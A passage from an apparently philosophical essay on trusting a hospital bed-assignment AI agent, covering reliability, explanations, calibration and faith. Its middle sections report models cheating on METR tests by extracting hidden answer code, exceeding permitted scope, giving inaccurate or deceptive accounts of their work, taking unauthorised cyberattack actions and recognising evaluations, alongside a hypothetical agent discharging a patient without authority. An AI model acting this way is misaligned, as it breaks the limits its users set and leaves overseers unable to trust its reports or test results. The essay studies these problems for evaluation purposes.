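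They also raise two objections themselves. First, suppose a system that usually agrees with cancer specialists tells a patient with cancer that he is healthy. The system is still reliable by the definition, but it is unclear whether his doctors may go on relying on it as before. Second, researchers rarely have all the relevant evidence, so they can give too much weight to the few indicators they do have. A supplier makes this mistake more likely if it publishes an impressive accuracy figure but nothing about its data.

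Engineers who work on explainable AI tend to want more than reliability. In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, Páez summarises their view that to trust a system is to understand how it actually reaches its decisions. A good argument for this view is that a system can be right for reasons that will not last. Suppose nurses use a portable scanner only for patients who are too ill to move. The agent learns that a scan from the portable machine means a very sick patient, and this works for 300 nights. Then the hospital buys more portable scanners and uses them for everyone, so the pattern no longer holds. Dr Lind could not have foreseen this problem from the record, but might have from a list of what influenced the agent's choices.

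LIME lists the features that influenced a single prediction by fitting a simpler model to the system's behaviour on similar cases. If the system predicts flu, LIME might list sneezing and a headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Durán and Pozzi also describe a neural network that sorted photographs of people into criminals and non-criminals, with a reported accuracy of 95%. Once we know that it relied on features such as the curve of the mouth, we can see why no judge should use it, whatever its accuracy.

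Durán and Pozzi reply that an explanation needs checking too. The simpler model may misdescribe the system or leave out something important, and a company could design it to hide a bias. A second tool could check the first, but it would need checking as well. Eventually people must either reach a tool they can inspect for themselves or accept one on trust. They add that people can know how a system reached an answer without knowing whether the answer is right. For example, a doctor may learn that a system classified a mole as melanoma because it was asymmetrical and wider than 6 mm, and still not know whether it is melanoma.

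The second point seems correct, but the regress is less troubling than it looks. If LIME attributes the agent's choice to the portable scanner, an engineer can change that entry in the patient's data and see whether the choice changes. After enough such tests, LIME has a performance record of its own, and no second tool is needed to check it. This is a reliabilist way of checking an explanation, so the two sides have less to disagree about than they suppose. The agent's record gives its failure rate under past conditions, and an explanation helps identify the conditions on which that rate depends.

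It also matters who gets the explanation and when. Dr Lind cannot read one in theatre, but the engineers who approve the agent months earlier can. Páez proposes tolerable degrees of opacity that depend on how much trust the intended use requires. Someone who talks to a companion robot may not care how it chooses its words, but the health service that provides it will want to know. Before the hospital hands the night shift to the bed's agent, it should at least know what the agent's choices depend on. Whether explanations make people trust a system more is a separate question for psychologists.

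### What counts as a success

So far the panel has been able to identify the correct choices. Sometimes the score depends heavily on how the evaluators judge the agent's actions.

METR (2026), a non-profit research group, met this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR gives AI models software tasks and compares their success with the time that skilled people need for the same work. A model has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may need much more or much less time, since the horizon does not measure how long it runs (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

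METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave an estimated time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

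Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is fair if the question is whether the model completes tasks within the rules, but it may understate what the model could have done if it had tried to solve the task that way. Counting the attempt as a success assumes that only getting the answer matters. Discarding it is neutral only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those attempts removes many of its failures and makes it look better than it is. In this case, discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

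According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are meant to take a person 16 hours or more. Even if a model completed all five, its failure rate on such tasks could be as high as 45%. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other evidence, including scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

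The hospital faces the same choice about scoring. Suppose the agent sometimes frees a second bed by discharging a third patient, which it has no authority to do. Those nights may be among the agent's best if the panel counts lives saved, but they are failures if it counts nights on which the agent did only what the hospital asked. Dr Lind needs to know which the panel counted before she can interpret its figure.

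### Finishing the job and staying within bounds

Even when a panel penalizes an agent for overstepping, averaging its scores can hide the problem. An update might raise the share of correct assignments from 97% to 99% and also make the agent more likely to discharge someone without asking. To notice this, the hospital would need separate records of correct assignments and overstepping.

OpenAI had a case of this kind in September 2026, when it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which follows a Wall Street Journal report, says that in the company's tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, relied on external tools when it was unsafe to do so, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release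 over safety concerns*, adds that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was also more capable at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing a task.

The improvement and the fault may be connected. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. An agent that gives up less easily will finish more tasks. But some obstacles are there for a reason, and a persistent agent may push through one when it should have stopped to ask. A good record of finished work is therefore weak evidence that an agent respects its limits, and if the record improves after an update, that may even be a reason to check again whether it does.

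Tests of overstepping can also give conflicting results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model it released in September, describes a test of whether a model will exceed its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the same two models in simulated cybersecurity work and found the opposite order. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra identified an action as outside its permitted scope and took it anyway.

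Both results could be right, because the institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and the two sets of tasks were different. But someone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have called GPT-6 Astra the safer model, the opposite of what they would have concluded from the institute's result alone. Whether an agent stays within bounds seems to depend on the situation at least as much as its competence does. A hospital would want to test the agent in the situations where its staff would be most tempted to break the rules, such as when no bed is free and a patient is dying on the ward.

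OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also resumed training its most capable models, which it had paused after a series of security incidents. It first cut off the models' internet access, which limits the harm a model can do during training but doesn't show how it would behave with access. According to OpenAI's own summary of its safety tests, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new version did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which is a serious fault in an agent whose reports form part of its record.

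### When the agent can recognise a test

All these figures come from tests, and an agent may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In the same summary quoted by thezvi, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

An agent that recognizes it is being tested might behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it concludes that nothing real is at stake. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of what GPT-6 Astra did. Because the effect could go in either direction, evaluators can't correct for it by marking every score down.

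Suppose the bed agent follows the hospital's rule whenever it recognises an audit. If it recognises all 300 audits, it will pass them all however it behaves on other nights, so the rule of three gives no bound on its failure rate on those nights. If it recognises 270, only the other 30 are informative, and the auditors would not know which 30 those were. The bound would then be 10% rather than 1%.

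A cleaner record may even be a reason for more concern. METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something more dangerous. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if later models showed far fewer such faults, since they could have learned to evade detection. thezvi goes further and takes similar scores from one version to the next as a sign that developers are losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. That is a guess about a trend, but METR's point applies to any inspector. If the panel misses half of the agent's mistakes, 300 apparently clean nights are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2%. If it misses all of them, the record is consistent with any failure rate. The hospital could estimate the share the panel misses by slipping some deliberately wrong assignments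 into the files and counting how many it catches.

The panel could also make its audits harder to recognise by picking past nights at random and reviewing what the agent did on them. The agent would then have no audit to notice while it worked. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes a related method, in which OpenAI forecasts misbehaviour by simulating how staff use Codex, the company's coding tool, so that the test resembles ordinary work.

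Random review works well for ordinary nights, because there are plenty of them, but it shows little about how the agent would handle the train crash, which may not have happened yet. To find that out, the hospital has to stage a crash with invented patients and records, and the more unusual the emergency, the harder it is to stage convincingly.

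## Whether the agent can tell when it may be wrong

A record of past performance gives Dr Lind the same failure rate for every night. If the agent is right 97% of the time, she can't tell from that rate whether tonight is one of the 3% of nights when it is wrong. The agent may have some evidence about this from how close its comparison of tonight's two patients was. Some philosophers have proposed that trust should depend on how well an agent assesses its own decisions as well as how often they are correct.

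### Knowing where one's trust gives out

Carter (2019), in *On behalf of a bi-level account of trust*, treats trusting as a performance with an aim, like archery. An archer aims to hit the target, and a trustor aims for the trustee to take care of things as entrusted. Either can succeed by luck, so Carter also considers whether trust is competent and apt. Trust is competent if it comes from a disposition to trust successfully often enough in normal conditions. It is apt if it succeeds because of that competence. In one of his examples, a police inspector asks a museum curator to help catch an art thief, knowing that the curator has always been trustworthy. The thief turns out to be the curator's lover, and the curator tosses a coin before deciding to help. The inspector's trust was competent and successful, but it succeeded because of the coin toss, so it was not apt.

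Trust can be apt even when it could easily have been misplaced. A basketball player may shoot well from inside his range without knowing where that range ends, and he could easily have tried the same shot from too far out. Carter's Mr X is in a similar position because he has read too many books on deal-making and overrates his own charm. He tells Mrs Y a secret and she keeps it, as she normally would, but he would just as readily have told her one that she could sell for a fortune.

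Carter therefore adds a second level. Trust is convictive, or fully apt, if it is apt and the trustor's competent assessment of the risk has guided it to aptness. Making the assessment is not enough, as in Carter's example of Sherlock, who correctly judges that he can safely trust Mrs Hudson with a task but, because he is bored, tosses a coin to decide whether to do so.

Dr Lind resembles Mr X if she leaves the agent on for an ordinary night but would also have left it on for a train crash. She needs some idea of which patients the agent handles badly, and she has to act on it. She may ignore the chance of a regional power cut, just as, on Carter's account, a lender may ignore the chance that the world's online banks will crash before the borrower repays him. Carter is writing about trust between people and sets aside the sense in which a climber trusts a rope, but his second level carries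 over to machines fairly easily because its requirements apply to the trustor.

### A variable for confidence

Muntean (2019), in *A Metacognitive Approach to Trust and a Case Study*, moves the assessment of risk from the trustor to the trustee and wants the agent's assessment of its own decision to guide Dr Lind. He attributes this idea to Carter, but in Carter's paper the trustor's own assessment guides her. The difference matters when the agent judges itself poorly. If it reports 99% confidence every night, a trustor who simply follows its reports will trust it every night, whereas Carter's trustor would want to know how reliable the reports are.

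Muntean's model starts with a world that can be in one of two states, w = 1 or w = −1. Say that w is 1 if the woman would gain more from the bed and −1 if the man would. The agent makes a noisy observation of this state, here by reading the patients' records, and the observation produces an internal decision variable, X_act. This variable follows a normal distribution centred on the true state:

X_act ~ N(w, σ_act²).

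A larger variance σ_act² means noisier evidence. The agent uses X_act to choose an action, a, and is right when a = w. Under the simplest rule, the agent gives the bed to the woman if X_act is above zero and to the man if it is below.

Muntean then adds a confidence variable, X_conf, which is also centred on w and has its own variance. A coefficient ρ measures how closely the noise in X_conf follows the noise in X_act. He takes this structure from the cognitive scientists Fleming and Daw, who used it to simulate how people evaluate their own decisions.

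Suppose that both variances are 1, that the two noises are independent (ρ = 0), and that each patient was equally likely to gain more. If X_act is 0.5, the agent gives the bed to the woman. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is right are e^(2 × 0.5) to 1, a probability of about 73%. If X_conf is 1, the odds become e^(2 × 1.5) to 1, or 95%. If X_conf is −1, they become e^(2 × −0.5) to 1, or 27%, and the agent can tell that it probably chose the wrong patient. If the two noises were identical (ρ = 1), X_conf would always equal X_act and add no information.

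Muntean uses these variables to define four conditions under which trust is rational. M is the agent's model of the world, and θ stands for the model's parameters.

- Accuracy-trust is rational when the agent is likely enough to represent the world correctly: t_acc = P(a = w | a, M, θ, X_act) ≥ T_acc, where T_acc is a threshold.
- Confidence-trust is rational when the agent's confidence improves on this figure: t_acc ≤ t_conf, where t_conf = P(a = w | a, M, θ, X_act, X_conf).
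- Artificial-trust is rational when the agent has, by design, "a certain number of high-level mechanisms", such as ways to handle uncertainty in its data and in its own model.
- Moral-confidence-trust is rational when confidence and a moral assessment, X_eth, together improve on accuracy alone: t_acc ≤ P(a = w | a, M, θ, X_eth, X_act, X_conf).

(Muntean prints t_acc with a comma in place of the bar, but he describes it as a conditional probability.)

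### When a warning fails the test

Confidence-trust requires that taking the agent's confidence into account does not lower the probability that it is right. When X_conf is 1, the probability rises from 73% to 95%, so Dr Lind's trust meets the requirement. When X_conf is −1, it falls to 27%, so her trust fails. She would be unwise to accept tonight's decision at 27%. But the requirement is a poor test of whether to accept a decision, because her trust would also fail if the probability fell from 99.9% to 99%, and would pass if it rose from 40% to 45%. It is an even worse test of the agent, because the agent fails exactly when it gives her a useful warning.

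No informative confidence variable can avoid this. The probabilities for each value of X_conf, weighted by how often that value occurs, average to the probability without X_conf, so if some are higher than that average, others must be lower. An agent passes for every value of X_conf only if its confidence is uninformative, since conditioning on it then changes nothing and the definition allows equality. Applying the test to the average doesn't help, because the two sides are then always equal and every agent passes.

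One fix is to let the agent use the second variable to change its decision. With the variances above, an agent that acts on X_act alone is right 84% of the time, while one that acts on the sum of the two variables is right 92% of the time. The second variable improves accuracy only because the agent now uses it to decide.

The other repair is to let the agent decline to decide. Muntean suggests this himself when he writes that an agent with low confidence should answer "unable to classify". His definition could then apply to the cases that the agent keeps. Trust in those cases would be rational if

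P(a = w | confidence ≥ c) ≥ T_acc,

where c is the confidence below which the agent hands the case to someone else. This version keeps the threshold from accuracy-trust and no longer penalises a warning.

To see how useful warnings can be, suppose two agents each make 1,000 bed assignments and get 100 wrong. One never gives a warning. The other flags 150 cases as doubtful, including 80 of its errors. That leaves 20 errors in the 850 cases it did not flag, or 2.4%, compared with 10% for the agent that gives no warnings.

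The agent without warnings is right 90% of the time, below Dr Lind's 95% threshold. She gains 1 from a correct choice and loses 20 from a wrong one, so over 1,000 nights this agent would leave her 1,100 worse off (900 − 100 × 20) than always holding the bed would. With the agent that gives warnings, she can hold the bed on the 150 flagged nights and accept the agent's choice on the other 850, which leaves her 430 better off (830 − 20 × 20).

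The flags have to be informative. An agent that flagged 150 cases at random would catch about 15 of its errors and still be wrong in 10% of the rest. An agent that flagged every case would make no unflagged errors, but someone else would have to make every decision. Someone also has to be able to take over. If the patients can't wait and only the junior doctor is available, she may do worse than her usual 85%, since cases that are hard for the agent may also be hard for her. But she could do much worse than usual and still improve on the agent, which was right in only 70 of the 150 flagged cases. Choosing at random between two patients would be right in about 75.

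Muntean's other two definitions have different weaknesses. One of them, artificial-trust, depends on what the designers have built. He has in mind an agent that can discard unreliable data, such as a blurred scan, and recognise when its own model doesn't fit the case. He mentions dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training, as a possible way to measure the agent's confidence. But the presence of a mechanism doesn't show that it works, since an agent that issued warnings at random would also have one.

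Moral-confidence-trust has the averaging problem and another of its own. Its formula still measures only the probability that a = w, which here means that the agent has correctly identified the patient who would gain more. Including X_eth therefore changes the result only if it is further medical evidence of who that patient is. If the agent correctly worked out that discharging a third patient would save more lives, a moral check ought to stop it from discharging that patient without permission, but the formula would not reflect the problem. Muntean's prose suggests a better design, in which the agent optimises a factual and a moral objective separately. Dr Lind could then require it to pass a threshold on each.

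### Measuring calibration

Many agents can report their confidence as a percentage instead of a yes-or-no flag. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated agent is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. Researchers often measure calibration with expected calibration error. They sort cases into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

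An agent can score perfectly on this measure and still be no help. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence. Its calibration error is zero, but it assigns the same confidence to its right and wrong answers. If the agent without warnings claimed 90% confidence every night, it would be perfectly calibrated, but Dr Lind still wouldn't know which nights to worry about. She also needs discrimination, which means higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

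The Brier score reflects both. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 if the agent was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. The agent that always claims 90% scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If the flagging agent states its true success rates, 97.6% for cases it doesn't flag and 46.7% for cases it does, its score is lower, at about 0.057, although both agents are perfectly calibrated and made the same number of errors.

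Nor can an agent expect to improve its Brier score by exaggerating. If its real chance of being right is q and it states p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

### Whether a reliability score is enough

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that people who work with AI need to know how reliable it is but do not need it to be morally trustworthy, meaning that it does the right thing for the right reasons. They think no current system can do this, and they claim it wouldn't help much if one could.

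Dorsch and Deroy's main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores calls about suspected child mistreatment. A high enough score makes an investigation mandatory. Below that, a human screener decides, but she doesn't know when the score is wrong. They imagine replacing the tool with a morally perfect person. That person could still misjudge a case, and the screener would be no better at noticing. It also wouldn't help if the tool had emotions and reported that fear lay behind a score of 15 out of 20, because the screener would then have to work out what had caused the fear.

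Dorsch and Deroy do see a use for moral trust when someone has no track record. You might let your partner cut your hair although she has never cut anyone's, because you know she will take care. They think the machine-learning systems they discuss do have a track record, because developers train them on data with known correct answers and can measure how often they succeed.

They propose that the tool give a second score for its own reliability. A screener would treat "80% confident that this case scores 18 out of 20" very differently from "20% confident". The tool should also explain the second score, for instance by reporting that its confidence would fall to 20% if the parent had no recent drug charges.

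They are right that good character doesn't reveal errors. A kind junior doctor can misread a scan as easily as an unkind one, and Dr Lind would rather know which scans she tends to misread. But the proposal has several problems.

One is technical. Dorsch and Deroy offer the F1-score as a measure of the system's confidence. It combines precision, P, the share of the system's positive results that are correct, with recall, R, the share of actual positives that it finds: F1 = 2PR/(P + R). With a precision of 80% and a recall of 60%, it is 0.69. But the F1-score describes performance over a whole set of cases, so the tool would attach the same 0.69 to every family and could not give 80% for one and 20% for another. They also mention that some methods, including the one behind the screening tool, estimate a probability for each case, which is closer to what the screener needs.

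The known answers may also address the wrong question. The tool predicts whether child welfare services will be involved with a family in the long run, which is not the same as whether a child is in danger. Parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly, and the score tends to rise with each report. If repeated reports also make later involvement more likely, the tool's predictions of involvement could be well calibrated but misleading about danger. Dr Lind's case is harder still, because only one patient gets the bed, so nobody observes how much it would have helped the other, and the panel's "correct" choices are also estimates.

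The argument also considers only one way people can be vulnerable to a machine. Dorsch and Deroy say the vulnerability would disappear if people relied on the system exactly when it was correct. That may be true of a tool that calculates a score, but an agent that selects its own steps could also report more confidence than its evidence supports, perhaps because cases it flags as uncertain count against it. Dr Lind would then need to know whether its reports were honest, which is close to the moral question that Dorsch and Deroy wanted to avoid. She could check past reports against outcomes, but an agent that recognised the check could pass it without being honest in other cases.

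Finally, they assume that a person reads the score and decides, which Dr Lind can't do from theatre. A score can help her only if the hospital has decided in advance what to do when it is low, such as hold the bed or wake a consultant.

### How well language models know their own limits

A confidence score also has to be accurate. An agent built on a language model can state its confidence when asked, and recent studies have compared these statements with the agent's results.

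*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models on six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. On average, the models gave their favoured answers 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be.

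The researchers varied difficulty without changing the task by asking the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached. The models then stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers checked this against US life tables. The models gave an average probability of 34.2% that their guesses were within one year, when the true figure was 9.6%. Models that reason at length before answering had an average calibration error of 0.037 on this task, compared with 0.150 for the rest. The pattern is a concern for critical decisions because Dr Lind most needs a warning in the hard cases. She should ask for the agent's calibration on those cases separately, since underconfidence on routine nights could hide overconfidence on bad ones.

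*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Some had answers that were nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, although Gemini was right more often (83% against 76%). A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, but one volunteer can't represent people in general.

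Five of the models had Brier scores worse (higher) than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and always claiming 25% confidence. This comparison is slightly unfair because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A better comparison is with the score each model would have got by claiming its average accuracy every time. Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored about 0.18, worse than it actually did, so its changing confidence carried real information. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right 69% of the time, would have scored 0.21, almost the same as its actual score. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored 0.25, better than its actual 0.367.

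Agents seem to judge their own work less well when they carry out a task with many steps than when they answer a question, which is simpler. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on three models. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each finished task and estimated the chance that the work was correct.

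| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the flagging agent in Dr Lind's example would score 0.86. The reviewers were far too optimistic and could barely tell good work from bad. Estimates made before any work began separated successes from failures slightly better for all three models, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. On one task, the estimate rose from 45% beforehand to 82% after the reviewer saw the solution, which failed.

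Asking the reviewers to look for bugs made them less overconfident, but GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally for good and bad work. A simple statistical correction to its original estimates cut its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, far more than asking for bugs did, but such a correction cannot make the estimates better at separating good work from bad. A hospital could likewise use past results to correct an overconfident agent, perhaps learning that "90%" means 60%, but the correction would not show which of the nights rated 90% were the bad ones.

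Agents can also remain optimistic when available evidence shows they are doing badly. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research, describes an agent that declared its system to be "in strong state" without comparing it to the baseline it was trying to beat. The system's average score was about 17, and the baseline was 3,395.

All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones may do better, though Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than Google's previous generation. There is also some evidence that models' internal states indicate their accuracy better than their stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it examined, but their stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal made it four to seven times better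 calibrated. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used agents' internal states to predict whether they would complete a task, and this worked better than methods based on the agents' output. A hospital could monitor an agent this way without relying on what the agent says about itself, but only if the supplier gave the hospital access to the model's internal workings.

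Training can improve an agent's statements of confidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent according to the Brier score of its confidence at each step, measured against whether it eventually completed the task. In a simulated household, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed tasks as often as before. In separate training on recorded attempts in three environments, discrimination (how well its confidence separated successes from failures) rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. However, in two of those environments, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output did at least as well.

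Hathidara also separated two abilities that an overall score combines. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. An early warning that tonight's patients are hard to compare would help Dr Lind, because the hospital could still call someone. The warning would not help her if the agent usually handles such patients well but has made a mistake tonight.

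## Faith: trusting beyond the evidence

Faith, in the secular sense, is continued reliance on someone or something when the evidence does not settle what they will do. Even a long record and well-calibrated warnings don't cover every night Dr Lind might face. Suppose casualties from a train crash arrive while she is in theatre. The agent's record includes hardly any such nights, and nobody has checked whether its stated confidence is reliable on them. If she leaves the agent on anyway, she is acting on faith.

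Taking a known risk is different from having faith. An agent that is right on 97% of ordinary nights may be wrong tonight, but its record supports the 97%, which is above her 95% threshold. On the night of the crash, she has either no such figure or one she made up.

### Accepting what one hopes is true

Faulkner (2023), in *On the Nature of Faith and its Relation to Trust and Belief*, sets three conditions for having faith that something is so. The person accepts it, evidence against it would not ordinarily make her stop accepting it, and her acceptance expresses a desire that it be true.

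Acceptance is weaker than belief. People can choose to accept something, within limits, though they can't accept what they believe to be false. Faulkner borrows the example of a stockbroker who has good reasons to think that the market will not recover. The stockbroker neither believes nor disbelieves that it will recover, yet he has faith that it will. Some philosophers reply that if he had faith, he would not be in doubt. Faulkner answers that faith would then involve believing against the evidence, which is irrational. He argues that it is better to say that faith requires only the absence of disbelief.

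Faith also requires wanting the belief to be true. In an example from Aquinas, devils believe that God exists but lack faith because they don't welcome it. Dr Lind has good reason to want the agent to cope with the crash, since she could then finish her operation with a clear conscience, but her wanting this isn't evidence that the agent will cope.

People can also have faith in a person, and this kind of faith resembles love. Faulkner describes a father who used to hound his daughter about her schoolwork but has learned to have faith in her. Years later he follows her career from a distance. He will be disappointed if she makes bad decisions, but none of his plans depend on what she decides, so Faulkner concludes that faith doesn't require reliance. The father's faith also puts her under no obligation, so he wouldn't be entitled to resent her failures as he might a broken promise.

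The main difference between faith and trust is that faith can remain reasonable against more contrary evidence. A mother whose son steals from her purse to buy drugs can give him the benefit of the doubt after the first theft. After enough thefts, she ought to believe he will steal again, and trusting him with the purse becomes unreasonable. Faulkner thinks she may still have faith that he will come good. If her faith hurts her, it is misplaced, but it is not defective as faith, because faith is limited only by what she can bring herself to accept.

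That seems right about the mother, who mostly risks her own money and peace of mind. But Dr Lind would be risking two patients who have not agreed to share her faith. If faith can be misplaced because it harms the person who has it, Dr Lind's can surely be misplaced because it harms her patients.

### Carrying on after a mistake

McKaughan and Howard-Snyder sum up their theory in *How Does Trust Relate to Faith?* with the slogan that faith is resilient reliance. In *Faith and resilience* (2022), they describe faith as resilient to challenges to relying on those one has faith in. On this theory, the father who only watches has faith in his daughter only if he still relies on her in some way. Their theory suits the hospital better than Faulkner's, since Dr Lind can't hand over a bed without relying on whoever assigns it.

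It also suggests why faith might be useful. An agent that is right on 97% of nights has about a 60% chance of making at least one mistake in its first 30. If Dr Lind gives up on any agent after its first mistake, she will probably discard a good one within a month.

But she doesn't need faith to avoid this. If the agent has been right on 291 of 300 nights, one more mistake lowers its success rate from 97% to about 96.7%, so she still has good evidence for using it. Faith changes her decision only when the evidence no longer supports keeping the agent on. Suppose the agent makes five mistakes in the next 30 nights, when a 3% failure rate would have produced about one. A trustor who follows the evidence would suspect that something had changed and switch the agent off until she knew what. One with enough faith would leave it on, and her resilience would deprive patients of their best chance.

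### From couples to a milk plant

Psychologists have given faith a place in the growth of trust between partners. In *Trust in close relationships* (1985), Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed that such trust has three components, which tend to develop in order:

1. Predictability concerns what the partner does. She has behaved consistently before, so you expect her to do so again.
2. Dependability concerns what she is like. You now trust the person rather than particular actions, for instance by relying on her to keep her promises.
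3. Faith concerns situations that neither of you has met before. You feel sure that she will be caring and responsive in them, although past behaviour can't show that she will.

Rempel, Holmes and Zanna surveyed established couples, whose answers fitted the division into three components. The sample was small by today's standards, and a survey of people who are already couples is better at showing that the components are distinct than at showing the order in which they develop.

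Muir, who studied how people work with machines, applied the model to automation from 1987 onwards. In her version, predictability is the consistency of the machine's actions, dependability is how far operators can rely on the machine as a whole, and faith is the expectation that it will perform in situations its past behaviour doesn't cover. She expected the components to develop in the same order as they do between partners.

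She and Moray tested this in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) with a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020) describes the task. An operator has to pump raw milk through a heater so that it comes out between 70 and 85°C. Cooler milk goes back to the vat and hotter milk is wasted. The operator can set the pump's rate by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. In some sessions, the researchers make the pump, or the display of its rate, inaccurate.

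Six male engineering students operated the plant and rated the pump on several scales after each run. These included predictability (how far they could predict its behaviour from moment to moment), dependability (how far they could count on it to do its job) and faith (how well it would cope with other states of the system in future). Muir and Moray then examined which of these ratings best predicted the students' overall trust at different stages. Faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability, and finally predictability, the reverse of the order they had expected.

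A plausible explanation is that new operators have seen too little of a machine to judge its consistency, so their trust must rest on a general expectation that it will cope. Researchers have cited the finding widely, but Lee repeated the experiment twice with Japanese students and got different results.

| Experiment | Participants | Best predictor of trust | Time in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
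| Muir and Moray | 6 men, all in engineering | Faith, then dependability, then predictability | 12% |
| Lee, first replication | 12 men, 7 in engineering | Dependability throughout | 64% |
| Lee, second replication | 6 women and 6 men, all in engineering | Dependability, except for faith at the end of training | 27% |

Lee suggests that people are now more used to automation than they were in the 1980s. That may be true, but there were other differences: Lee translated the questions into Japanese, didn't pay the bonus that Muir and Moray had paid, and didn't know the original pump settings. Excluding participants who had let the plant fail left only nine and ten people to analyse in the two replications. In the first, ratings of predictability and dependability were at times too closely related to separate statistically. We should also expect answers about dependability and trust to go together,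 because saying you can count on a pump is almost the same as saying you trust it.

None of these experiments establishes the order in which trust in machines develops. Muir and Moray's other results suggest that their operators had little faith in either philosophical sense. Any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced their trust, even when it did not affect the plant's overall performance, whereas the mother in Faulkner's example forgives far more.

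Schwartz, Yaeli and Shlomov (2023), in *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Based AI Automation Agents*, have since applied the three components to agents built on language models, without testing them. They describe faith as a commitment to shared goals and values that leads the trustor to take a leap. Between partners, such a commitment gives some reason to expect good behaviour in a new situation, because someone who cares about you will try to work out what you need. A pump has no such commitment, so this reason doesn't apply when a pump that works well at 20 litres a second is run at 80.

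### Trust that makes people trustworthy

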